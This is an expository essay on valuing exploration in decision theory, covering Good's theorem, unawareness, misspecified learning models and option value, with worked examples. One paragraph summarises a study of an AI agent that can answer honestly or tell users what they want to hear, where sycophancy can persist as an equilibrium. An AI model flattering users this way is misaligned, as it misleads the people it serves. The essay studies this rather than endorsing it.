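# Valuing exploration when some outcomes lie outside the agent's model

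## Exploration and the value of information

In decision theory, exploration means taking an action at least partly for what it may reveal. A geologist who drills a test well is exploring, and so is a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish to find out whether it is worth ordering again. Exploitation means taking whatever action looks best on present knowledge. The two compete because money spent on the test well cannot also go into a field that already produces. But an agent that never explores may keep choosing the second-best action indefinitely without learning that a better one exists.

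The usual way to value exploration is to compute the value of information, which is the gain an agent expects from choosing after an observation instead of before it. The agent computes this gain from the outcomes in its model and the probability and utility it assigns to each. This works very well for familiar kinds of gamble, but poorly when the best reason to explore is that one might find something nobody has thought of. An outcome the agent cannot describe has no probability or utility in its model, so it adds nothing to the calculated gain. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed various fixes, all of which start from the standard calculation.

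### Expected utility and a worked example

The calculation rests on expected utility, here in the form that the statistician Leonard Savage gave it in 1954. Savage began with states, which are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control, and outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In the illustration that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, uses, the state is whether it rains this afternoon and the outcome is whether the agent gets wet on her walk. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet a few conditions of coherence, then there is a probability P for the states and a utility U for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

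EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, or credences, which can be coherent without matching the frequencies in the world.

Suppose an agent has two actions, with payoffs measured in utility. The familiar action pays 10 for certain. The novel action pays 20 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 8. If the agent has to choose now, it should take the familiar action. But suppose it can first learn, without losing any utility, what the novel action would pay. It will then take the novel action if the payoff is 20 and the familiar one otherwise, so its expected payoff before learning this is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.

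| | Novel action would pay 20 (probability 0.4) | Novel action would pay 0 (probability 0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the familiar action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the novel action | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Learn first, then choose | 20 | 10 | 14 |

The value of the information is 14 − 10 = 4, and 4 is also the most that the agent should pay for it. In general, if the observation has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, then

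VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

where EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of act a once the agent has taken result eₖ into account. It is the expected best after looking, minus the best before looking.

Information has value here only because it might change the agent's choice. The agent might have an imperfect test instead of the perfect answer. If the test is right 75 percent of the time, whichever payoff is the true one, a favourable result has probability 0.45 and raises the chance of the 20 to two thirds, enough to make the novel action worth taking. After an unfavourable result, the agent takes the familiar action and gets 10. The agent's expected payoff is 11.5 with the test and 10 without it, so the test is worth 1.5. A test that is right only 55 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result leaves the novel action with an expected payoff of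 about 9, and the agent would take the familiar action whatever the result.

Often no test is available, and the agent can learn an action's payoff only by taking it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) write the value of an action here as the sum of its immediate expected payoff and the discounted value of facing the same problem tomorrow with beliefs updated on what the action revealed. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives later payoffs less weight. In the example, if the novel action yields the same payoff every time, trying it once lowers the expected payoff from 10 to 8 in that period but raises it from 10 to 14 in every later period. The trial is worthwhile if δ exceeds one third, so all but a very impatient agent should explore. This depends on the agent being able to return to the familiar action after a bad result. The value of keeping such a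 choice available is called its option value.

### Good's theorem

In the example the information was worth 4, and the weakest test was worth 0. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that, in Savage's theory, free information is never worth less than 0. Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. The probability that the horse wins, given only that the champion jockey will ride it, may be correct, and so may the probability given much more evidence. Why then should anyone prefer to base a bet on the second? Good answered that an agent with coherent preferences expects to do at least as well by collecting the further evidence first. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s without publishing it. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument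 in 1931, and Savage proved a version in 1954.

The proof is short. An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of a single act, the best one on present beliefs. Call it a*. Its expected utility is an average over the possible results of the observation:

EU(choose now) = Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(a* | eₖ)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result:

EU(look first) = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ)

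The act a* is still available after any result eₖ, so the best act at that point is at least as good as a*. Each term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term of the first, which makes the second sum at least as large as the first. Schwarz states this step more generally in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The inequality is strict if at least one result with positive probability would make a* no longer the best choice.

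The theorem is about what the agent expects, so a true observation can still leave it worse off. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example with three equally likely kinds of weather. Staying indoors is worth 8 in all of them. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, so its expected value is 7 and the agent stays in. If the agent learns that it is not raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10 and the agent goes out. If the day is in fact windy, it gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have got by staying in. Asking whether it is raining was still the right policy, because the agent gains 6 if it is sunny, loses 2 if windy and breaks even if rainy, an average gain of 4/3.

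The proof uses several premises, and most of them are easy to miss because the notation carries them silently.

- The agent has a fixed list of hypotheses, mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. An observation can strike hypotheses off the list or shift probability among them. It cannot add one.
- The observation is truthful, and the agent knows in advance the set of possible results, exactly one of which will occur.
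- The agent is certain that it will update by conditioning, which means adopting as its new probability for each hypothesis the old probability of that hypothesis given the result. It is also certain that it will then choose the best act by those new probabilities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a compulsive loser who conditions correctly and then picks the worst act; the theorem gives that person no reason to look.
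- Looking costs nothing, and it leaves the hypotheses and the available acts as they were. Testing whether a match is dry by striking it breaks this condition.

Relaxing some of these assumptions can reverse the result, as Schwarz shows with a plot summary that spoils a crime novel. Others are stronger than the theorem needs. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to observations that make a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms dropped nearly every assumption about the observation, even allowing an agent that expects an input it cannot specify. He kept a condition of trust, which requires the agent's present probability for each hypothesis to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. Good's theorem can therefore hold even when the agent cannot describe the observation beforehand. But this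 generalised proof still assumes a fixed list of states and acts over which the agent already has probabilities, and the observation only makes hypotheses on that list more or less likely.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

How much that fixed list matters depends on what kind of ignorance the agent has. *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2015) reports an experiment that separates three kinds by showing people the same lottery in three ways. The lottery had seven possible outcomes: a loss of 20 euros, a loss of 1 euro, a chocolate bar, and gains of 6, 8, 10 and 14 euros. In each of sixteen periods, participants chose between this lottery and a sure sum.

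One group saw every outcome with its probability. This is risk, which the novel action in the worked example also involves. Another group saw all seven outcomes but no probabilities. This is ambiguity, where the agent can list the possible outcomes but has no settled probabilities for them. The idea goes back to Frank Knight and to Daniel Ellsberg, who argued that in many cases people do not act as if they had definite numerical probabilities, and could not be expected to. According to *Ambiguity and awareness*, the standard treatment gives the agent several probability distributions at once. Suppose our agent knows only that the novel action's chance of paying 20 is between 0.2 and 0.6. The value of learning the payoff first then varies with that chance. It is 2 at 0.2, rises to 5 at 0.5, and falls to 4 at 0.6. Even so, the calculation includes only outcomes the agent is aware of.

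The last group started with only the four gains on the screen. The loss of 1 euro appeared in the sixth period, the chocolate bar in the eleventh and the loss of 20 euros in the sixteenth, unless a participant had already drawn that outcome by choosing the lottery. Until an outcome appeared, participants were unaware of it, meaning that they had no representation of it as a possibility. They knew from the instructions that the list was incomplete, so they also had awareness of unawareness, the belief that there were possibilities they could not describe. When all participants later faced ordinary lotteries with everything displayed, those who had encountered the hidden outcomes chose the high-variance lotteries least often, and those who had seen all the probabilities chose them most often. Mengel and colleagues measured later attitudes to risk, so the result does not show how much anyone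 valued an outcome that was still hidden.

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter reveals the missing outcomes on a schedule. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. Her decision table has two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so her table has no column for that outcome and no probability, even a low one, that she could adjust. Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so for them a lapse of attention is a form of unawareness, just as a gap in science is.

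The conservationist is unaware of the missing state, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, shows that people's choices can distinguish the two conditions. An event is null for an agent if the agent's preferences among acts don't depend on what those acts would yield in that event. If the agent is certain that the moth will leave native plants alone, the event that it eats them is null, but the event that it leaves them alone is not, since the agent is willing to bet on it. If the agent is unaware of the whole question, both events are null.

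### An outcome that is not on the list

In the earlier example, the familiar action pays 10 and the novel one pays 20 or 0. If the novel action could also pay 100, a payoff the agent has never conceived of, the agent would still compute the value of learning the payoff before choosing as 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 − 10 = 4.

Suppose an observer who knows about the payoff of 100 gives it a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 between the 20 and the 0 in the same proportions as before. For this observer, the information is worth 4.86. If the probability is 0.05 instead, the information is worth 5.7, and the novel action becomes the better choice without the information, because its expected payoff is 12.6. The agent's own figure is 4 in both cases, and would still be 4 if the unlisted payoff were a gain or a loss of a million.

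Good's theorem still holds for this agent. Under its own model, the agent expects to gain from looking, and it is right that it has nothing to lose by looking for free. But the theorem doesn't establish whether its estimate of 4 is close to the true value of looking, which matters once looking costs 5.

Suspecting that its list of possible outcomes is too short does not, by itself, help the agent. In the framework of *Partial Awareness* (2018), an agent may know that some property it cannot name distinguishes two objects and still have to value them alike under the strictest axiom. A weaker axiom lets the unnamed property count, much as an investor may prefer one stock to another without being able to give a reason, but it does not specify how much the property should count. Halpern and colleagues point out that the agents in their basic model act with certainty that the truth is among their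 current hypotheses, even after surprises have repeatedly forced them to abandon earlier ones. If such an agent knew which hypotheses it was missing, it could assign them a little probability and recalculate, but knowing only that some are missing does not tell it which outcomes to include or what their payoffs would be. This leaves open how the agent should value exploration when the missing outcomes may be the best reason to explore and may also be the best reason not to.

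## Why the standard calculation misses what the model leaves out

An agent that uses an incomplete model to calculate the value of information may misjudge the value of a single experiment. The error matters more when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, because its choices then determine what evidence it sees. If it never takes an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct its beliefs about that action.

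### Surprises count for nothing

Halpern and colleagues study an agent that is unsure how its actions cause their effects. It assigns probabilities to several causal models, takes the action with the highest expected value, and updates the probabilities on what it observes. A steady state is a combination of beliefs and an action where the action is the best one given the beliefs, and what the agent observes after taking it leaves the beliefs unchanged. The agent therefore keeps taking the same action.

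This definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain that the sun won't rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it. The sun would rise either way, but they have never skipped the ritual, so every morning turns out as they predicted.

Skipping the ritual once would settle the question. The standard calculation includes a term for the value of what the tribe would learn, but this term is zero because the tribe gives probability 1 to a model in which it already knows what would happen. Being more patient would not change the tribe's decision. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and the tribe calculates that skipping it today and resuming tomorrow is worth 9 less, whatever δ is.

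How much doubt would the tribe need before a test was worthwhile? The payoffs of 9 and 0 fit a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that costs 1. Suppose the tribe gives probability p to the sun's rising anyway. If it does, skipping the ritual gains 1 today and 1 on every later day. If it doesn't, the tribe loses 9 today and then goes back to the ritual. The test is worthwhile when

p > 9(1 − δ) / (10 − 9δ)

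With δ = 0.99, this threshold is about 8 percent. A tribe with a 10 percent doubt would skip the ritual once and then give it up, but a tribe with a 5 percent doubt would continue forever. Its doubt would stay at 5 percent because both models predict a sunrise after the ritual. So an agent can assign a hypothesis some probability and still consider it too unlikely to test.

Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty makes people hunt cobras and the hunting gets rid of them. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty (the cost of paying it) and −2 without it (the harm from the snakes), so he introduces it. But people breed cobras to collect the money, some snakes escape, and the population grows. His payoff is −5. His model gives this result no probability, so he abandons the model and withdraws the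 bounty.

The governor valued exploration no more than the tribe did, but only he learned. He chose the bounty for its immediate payoff, and his model happened to be wrong about that action. An agent that is too optimistic about an untried action has a reason to take it, and will often discover its mistake. An agent that is too pessimistic will avoid the action and keep its mistaken belief. The errors that last therefore tend to be about actions that are better than the agent thinks, which are the actions exploration is supposed to find.

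The example also makes it easy for the governor to correct his mistake. Halpern and colleagues specify in advance what he will believe after an observation he thought impossible, and they give him the true model. They treat these fallback beliefs as the analyst's description of his behaviour, since he does not foresee them himself. A real governor might instead have blamed the weather for what he observed and doubled the bounty.

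### Beliefs that never settle

Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if actions have no random effects and the true model is among those the agent could fall back on. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. The tribe example shows that the steady state can still be the wrong one.

When effects are random, the agent may never reach a steady state. It may also explore without benefit, taking an inferior action because its models imply that the result could distinguish between them when it never does. In Halpern and colleagues' example of endless switching, the agent has two actions, which we can think of as pulling a left or a right lever. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent considers only two models, and both are wrong.

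| | Chance that the right lever pays | Chance that the left lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the agent starts out favouring model R and pulls the right lever. The lever pays half the time, which is what model L predicts. Each success multiplies the odds on R against L by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.75, so odds of 9 to 1 fall below 1 to 1 after eight of each. The agent now favours L and pulls the left lever, which also pays half the time. R predicts this, so the odds shift back towards R, and the agent keeps switching between the levers forever.

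No single outcome rules out either model, since both allow both payoffs on both levers. The agent therefore never gets the kind of shock that made the governor drop his model. Neither model fits the long-run record, in which both levers pay half the time, but the agent only compares the models with each other and never checks whether either one fits. The switching happens to be harmless here because the levers are equally good.

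Misspecification is not always harmless. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out the long-run behaviour of an agent with two actions and two models that uses Thompson sampling. In each period, the agent draws one of its models at random, according to the probabilities it currently gives them, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. It therefore explores without calculating the value of exploring. When the models disagree about which action is best, the outcome depends on which model better fits the payoffs from each action. Dai and colleagues measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a predicted probability distribution is from the true one.

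| Regime | Which model fits better | Long-run beliefs | Long-run loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Each model fits better when the agent takes that model's best action | Certainty in one model; early luck decides which | None, or the full difference between the actions |
| Uniform dominance | One model fits better under both actions | Certainty in that model | None if its best action is truly the better one |
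| Self-defeating | Each model fits worse when the agent takes that model's best action | Permanent fluctuation between the models | The difference between the actions, times the share of periods in which the agent takes the worse one |

The two levers have the self-defeating pattern. Dai and colleagues also apply their classification to a monopolist that is learning about demand. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm believes it will sell an average of either 12 − p or 8 − p units at price p. Its best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. True demand is 12.5 − 1.5p, which is more sensitive to price than either model predicts. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3.5 units, while the models predict 6 and 2, so the low-demand model fits better. At a price of 4, it sells 6.5 units, while the models predict 8 and 4, so the high-demand model fits better. The firm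 therefore keeps switching between the two prices forever. It earns 21 at the high price and 26 at the low one. By symmetry it charges each half the time, so it earns an average of 2.5 less per period than if it always charged 4.

Now suppose that true demand is 7.5 − 0.5p, so buyers respond less strongly to price than the firm thinks. At 6 it sells 4.5 units, which is closer to the high-demand prediction, and at 4 it sells 5.5, which is closer to the low-demand prediction. Each price now produces evidence for the model that led the firm to charge it, so more data at either price would not help. The high price earns 27 and the low price 22, so if the firm settles on the low price, it earns 5 less in every period than it would at the high price.

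The more wrong models an agent has, the less likely it is to keep switching among all of them forever. In one random version of the problem, Dai and colleagues show that the chance of a point at which the evidence for m models balances is 2^(1−m), which is 1 in 2 for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. An agent with many wrong models will usually discard most of them and either settle on one or keep switching among a few.

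Economists call the resting points of this kind of learning Berk–Nash equilibria. The agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the models that best fit the data that action produces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) emphasises that the agent's behaviour determines which data count, since it sees nothing from the paths it does not take. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the best-fit condition holds even if every model the agent has is inconsistent with the data. The tribe's false model, by contrast, fits everything the tribe sees. For agents with a continuum of models, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows down which of these equilibria learning can reach. These results describe where an agent can settle, so they do not cover the self-defeating regime,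 in which the agent never settles.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses the same kind of equilibrium to study an AI agent that can either answer honestly or tell users what they want to hear. With the paper's misspecified model, honesty is the only equilibrium if honest answers earn a reward more than half the time and sycophantic answers less than half the time. If honest answers earned a reward 90 percent of the time and sycophantic answers 60 percent, honesty would still earn more reward, but it would no longer be the only equilibrium. With a correct model, the one-half threshold doesn't matter.

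### When free information makes things worse

In all these cases the agent gets too little from its evidence. Free information can also leave the agent worse off in expectation, despite Good's theorem that its expected value is never negative. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows this for an agent that has correct probabilities for every event it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs. What the agent is aware of varies with the state of the world, so its awareness is evidence about the state. The agent misreads this evidence because it treats it asymmetrically.

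The following example, which is not Galanis's own, shows how this can happen. A farmer's soil is of type A, B or C, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A treatment gains her 7 if the soil is A or C and loses her 7 if it is B. With no further information, she would expect to gain 1 from the treatment and would go ahead. Before she decides, a laboratory offers her a free and truthful report. If the soil is A, the report rules out C, and if the soil is C, it rules out A. If the soil is B, the report identifies it by a fungus that she has never heard of.

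Suppose she reads that the soil is not C. Taking this at face value, she raises her probability for B from 3/7 to 3/5 and decides against the treatment. She does the same if she reads that the soil is not A, and she also decides against treatment if the report identifies B. So she never treats the soil, and her expected payoff falls from 1 to 0. If she had known about the fungus, she would have seen that a report that didn't mention it ruled out B, and her expected payoff would have risen to 4. She can use a mention of the fungus as evidence, but she can't use the lack of one, because she doesn't know that the report could have mentioned it. Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent knows all the possible results of an observation beforehand.

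The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by conditioning. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, because whether someone will update correctly is an empirical question. A person might have a stroke, and psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence. Even an agent that plans to condition and always does so can reasonably give some probability to failing.

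Neth's agent, Ann, knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or decline to bet. On her present beliefs, the bet is worth −$0.50, so she should decline. Someone offers to tell her the result of the first toss before she decides. If she conditions on the result, she will still decline. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will instead commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90 percent confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and place the bet. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, and she should refuse to look.

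The information in that example is useless even to someone who conditions. Neth gives another in which it is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one toss Ann ought to think that the next has a 2/3 chance of landing the same way. A modest bet, which wins or loses $1, would then be worth 1/3 to her. A reckless bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, would be worth −2. If she thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact to the first toss and place the reckless bet, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact by becoming 90 percent confident. At that figure the two bets tie, so she would have to become slightly more confident than that.)

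Neth thinks this may explain why some people refuse medical tests. They may fear that they or their doctors will read too much into the result and start unnecessary treatment. He also proves a general result for agents whose mistakes in updating don't depend on which act is best. For such an agent, any positive probability of a mistake makes information harmful in some decision problem, and doubts about its own updating never make information more valuable.

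An agent that expects to encounter something outside its model has a further reason to doubt that it will respond well, because conditioning does not cover results it could not describe beforehand. But Neth's theorem that doubt never raises the value of information does not apply here. The cobra governor did not condition when he dropped his model, since the model gave his observation probability zero. He switched to a different model and chose better as a result.

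### A prior that covers every computable hypothesis

One reply to these problems is that the agent should start with a model that leaves nothing out. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that comes close. It covers every hypothesis, or rule for predicting the agent's observations, that a computer program could express. A program n bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight and none gets zero. Later work extended the prior to agents whose actions affect what they observe.

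This would help with some of the failures. The governor would have given some probability to snake breeding, and the agent with the levers would have considered the possibility that both pay half the time. Dai and colleagues note that beliefs generally concentrate on the truth if the agent's set of models includes the true one and the data can distinguish it from the others.

The tribe might still never skip its ritual. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the prior does not specify the language. Suppose that in the tribe's language the true model takes 20 more bits than the ritual model. If these are the only serious candidates, the true model starts with a probability of about one in a million. By the earlier formula, a test would be worthwhile only if δ were within about a ten-millionth of 1, which would mean giving a sunrise 10,000 years away about two thirds of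 the weight of tomorrow's. Observing more mornings would not help, because both models predict what the tribe sees as long as it keeps up the ritual. With Thompson sampling, the tribe would draw the true model about once in a million days, so it would find out after nearly 3,000 years on average.

A prior over programs also doesn't supply utilities. If the agent's payoff is a number that it observes, some of the programs will predict payoffs the agent has never seen, including the unlisted 100 in the earlier example. But if the agent has to judge how good an unfamiliar outcome would be, a program can predict that outcome without giving its utility.

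This prior is also impossible to calculate exactly, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce a given output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how far off the approximation still is.

Restricting the hypotheses to a finite set makes the problem solvable in principle but often not in practice. Halpern and colleagues allow for an agent that gives positive probability to every causal model of its variables and is therefore never surprised. With ten yes-or-no variables in a fixed causal order, where each can depend on all the earlier ones, there are 2^1023 (about 10^308) such models, and none of them includes an eleventh variable. Dai and colleagues point out that the best balance between exploring and exploiting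 is also in general intractable to compute, since the agent has to plan for every set of beliefs it might come to hold.

Halpern and colleagues cite Bramley and colleagues (2017), who argue that people keep a single hypothesis about how causes are connected and make small changes to it as evidence comes in. An artificial agent with limited computing power can consider more hypotheses, but still only a small part of the full set.

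## Option value when future possibilities are unforeseen

An agent that cannot list everything it might learn can still avoid irreversible choices. If it leaves a forest standing, it can respond later to whatever it has learned, including things nobody has thought of yet. Economists can calculate the value of this flexibility when they can list the possible discoveries, and they have also tried to value it without such a list.

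### Quasi-option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation when development is irreversible and the agent will know more later. Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. Michael Hanemann developed the idea in 1989.

Suppose an agent owns a wild site. Developing it now is worth 15. If the agent waits, it can later either preserve the site permanently or develop it for a payoff of 10. Preservation will turn out to be worth 40 with probability 0.3, perhaps because a plant there has a medical use, and 0 otherwise.

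If the agent learns nothing while it waits, its best later choice is to preserve the site, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 = 12. Developing now is worth 15, so it should develop now. But if the agent will learn what preservation is worth before the later choice, it can preserve the site if that value is 40 and develop if it is 0. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19, so the agent should wait. The quasi-option value is the increase in the value of waiting, 19 − 12 = 7.

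A second measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible investment to a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy something at a fixed price. They define option value as the best the agent can do if it can act now or later and will learn in between, minus the best it can do if it must act now or never. In the example this is 19 − 15 = 4.

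Fisher (2000) argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they were not. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains the difference. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds to the value of waiting, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much better it is to wait and learn than to act now. Without learning, an agent who waits would give up 15 now for a site worth only 12, a loss of 3. Subtracting that loss from the quasi-option value of 7 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 4.

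| Quantity | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value of developing | Develop now, minus never develop | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Simple option value | Wait without learning, minus never develop | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| Quasi-option value | Wait and learn, minus wait without learning | 19 − 12 = 7 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | Best choice with waiting and learning, minus best choice if it is now or never | 19 − 15 = 4 |

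Traeger uses "simple option value" for the value of being able to develop late even if the agent learns nothing. It is zero here because an agent that learned nothing would preserve the site anyway. If late development yielded 13 instead of 10, it would be 1. Traeger proves that the agent should develop now only if the net present value is at least the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. A positive quasi-option value alone therefore does not justify waiting. If developing now yielded 22, the quasi-option value would still be 7, but the net present value would be 10, so the agent should develop and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero.

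Published figures for quasi-option value need careful reading, because the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the quantity that is 4 here. The chapter reviews the few attempts to measure it. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in an Iowa lake. The compensation they wanted for committing now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

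Like the value of information, both measures count only the outcomes on the agent's list. (If the agent had a range of probabilities instead of 0.3, its option value could be a range too.) But an agent that waits would also benefit from a use of the site that nobody has imagined yet, if it noticed that use in time. So the agent may have good reason to give something up for flexibility even when it can't say what the flexibility is for.

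### What choices among menus reveal

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) shows how to work back from an agent's demand for flexibility to the possibilities behind it. The agent chooses among menus, sets of options from which it will pick one later. A diner who is certain she will want steak next month gains nothing from a menu that also has salad. If she strictly prefers the menu with both to each single-dish menu, she must think she might want either.

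Kreps assumed two things about the agent's ranking of menus. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and an option that adds nothing to a menu adds nothing to a larger menu containing it. He proved that an agent with such a ranking behaves as if it had a set of possible future tastes, would discover its taste before choosing, and valued each menu x as

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the options b in x

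where s is a possible taste and U(b, s) is the utility of option b under that taste. "Taste" covers anything that would change the agent's later choice, including news about medicinal plants.

Suppose the owner of the site values a later choice between preservation and development at 19, a commitment to preserve at 12, and a commitment to develop late at 10. Here is one set of two tastes that fits these values. Under taste A, preservation is worth 12 and development 3. Under taste B, preservation is worth 0 and development 7. Adding across the two tastes, preservation alone totals 12, development alone totals 10, and the best option under each taste totals 12 + 7 = 19. These are the figures from the earlier example with the probabilities already multiplied in, but the owner only had to rank the menus, without mentioning a plant or a probability.

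Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, applied the same idea to an agent who knows that her list of states is incomplete. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of someone who has considered whether it will rain but not whether there will be a revolution in Haiti, where she could invest. She treats "rain" as a single state, although it covers both rain with a revolution and rain without one. She would be willing to commit today to one action for rain and another for no rain if she thought her list was complete, but if she suspects it is incomplete, she will want to keep some choice open even within each state she foresees. Kreps therefore proposed asking the agent "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future".

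This behaviour separates an agent that is aware of its unawareness from one that gives zero probability to everything off its list. Dekel and colleagues use the example of long and short contracts. One reason to prefer a short contract is that the near future is easier to foresee than the distant future. An agent that gave every unlisted event zero probability would not have this reason, because it would see no disadvantage in leaving those events out.

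Kreps's approach also avoids a difficulty in Peter Fishburn's 1970 proposal to build states out of payoffs. With two actions, every pair of possible payoffs, one for each action, is a state, so nothing that affects the agent can be missing, whatever its cause. But to get probabilities for those states by Savage's method, the agent would have to rank every imaginable bet on them, and almost none of those bets could ever exist. Choices between menus are much closer to those people actually face, such as whether to sign a lease with a break clause.

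### Making the implied tastes unique

Kreps's theorem does not uniquely determine an agent's tastes, because several sets of tastes can fit the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider an agent with three options that always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. At least two sets of tastes produce that ranking.

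| | Utilities under the three tastes in set 1 | Utilities under the three tastes in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option b₁ | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Option b₂ | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Option b₃ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In set 1, any single option totals 4, any pair totals 5 and the full menu totals 6. In set 2, the totals are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, although every taste in set 1 has a tie between options and no taste in set 2 does. Merging them produces a third set that gives the same ranking. So the number of tastes doesn't yet measure how uncertain the agent is about the future.

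Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. For example, suppose a menu contains b₁ and a coin toss between b₂ and b₃, and a coin toss between b₁ and b₂ is added. With set 1, the added coin toss is never the agent's sole favourite, so the menu is worth 5 with or without it. With set 2, it is the best item under the middle taste and raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. An agent that strictly prefers the menu with the added coin toss therefore can't have the tastes in set 1.

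A theorem shows that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each future taste obeys expected utility. The main condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it may also randomise among the items on its menu. The theorem also drops the assumption that a larger menu is always at least as good. Someone who fears temptation may prefer to keep an item off the menu, and the theorem then identifies both the tastes for which she wants flexibility and those for which she wants to commit herself.

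The result depends on how the agent combines its tastes. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that an agent that never finds a larger menu worse can also be described as judging each menu by the taste under which that menu does worst. An agent that likes longer menus could therefore be adding up its prospects or preparing for the worst case, and its ranking of menus without lotteries would be the same.

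### What the right value would be

These theorems show that an agent can coherently value flexibility even if it cannot describe a single contingency that would make the flexibility useful. But they derive the agent's tastes from its ranking of menus and don't provide a way to find that ranking. One owner might pay 1 to keep the site intact and another might pay 1,000, and both could satisfy every axiom. The agent therefore has to decide for itself how much exploration is worth, which is what it wanted to know in the earlier sections.

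The derived tastes don't include a probability of discovery either. In the site example, taste A contributes 12 to the value of preservation and 3 to the value of development. A probability of 0.3 with payoffs of 40 and 10 gives these numbers, and so does a probability of 0.06 with payoffs of 200 and 50. The owner would make the same choices among menus whether she expected a modest discovery that is fairly likely or a large one that is rare.

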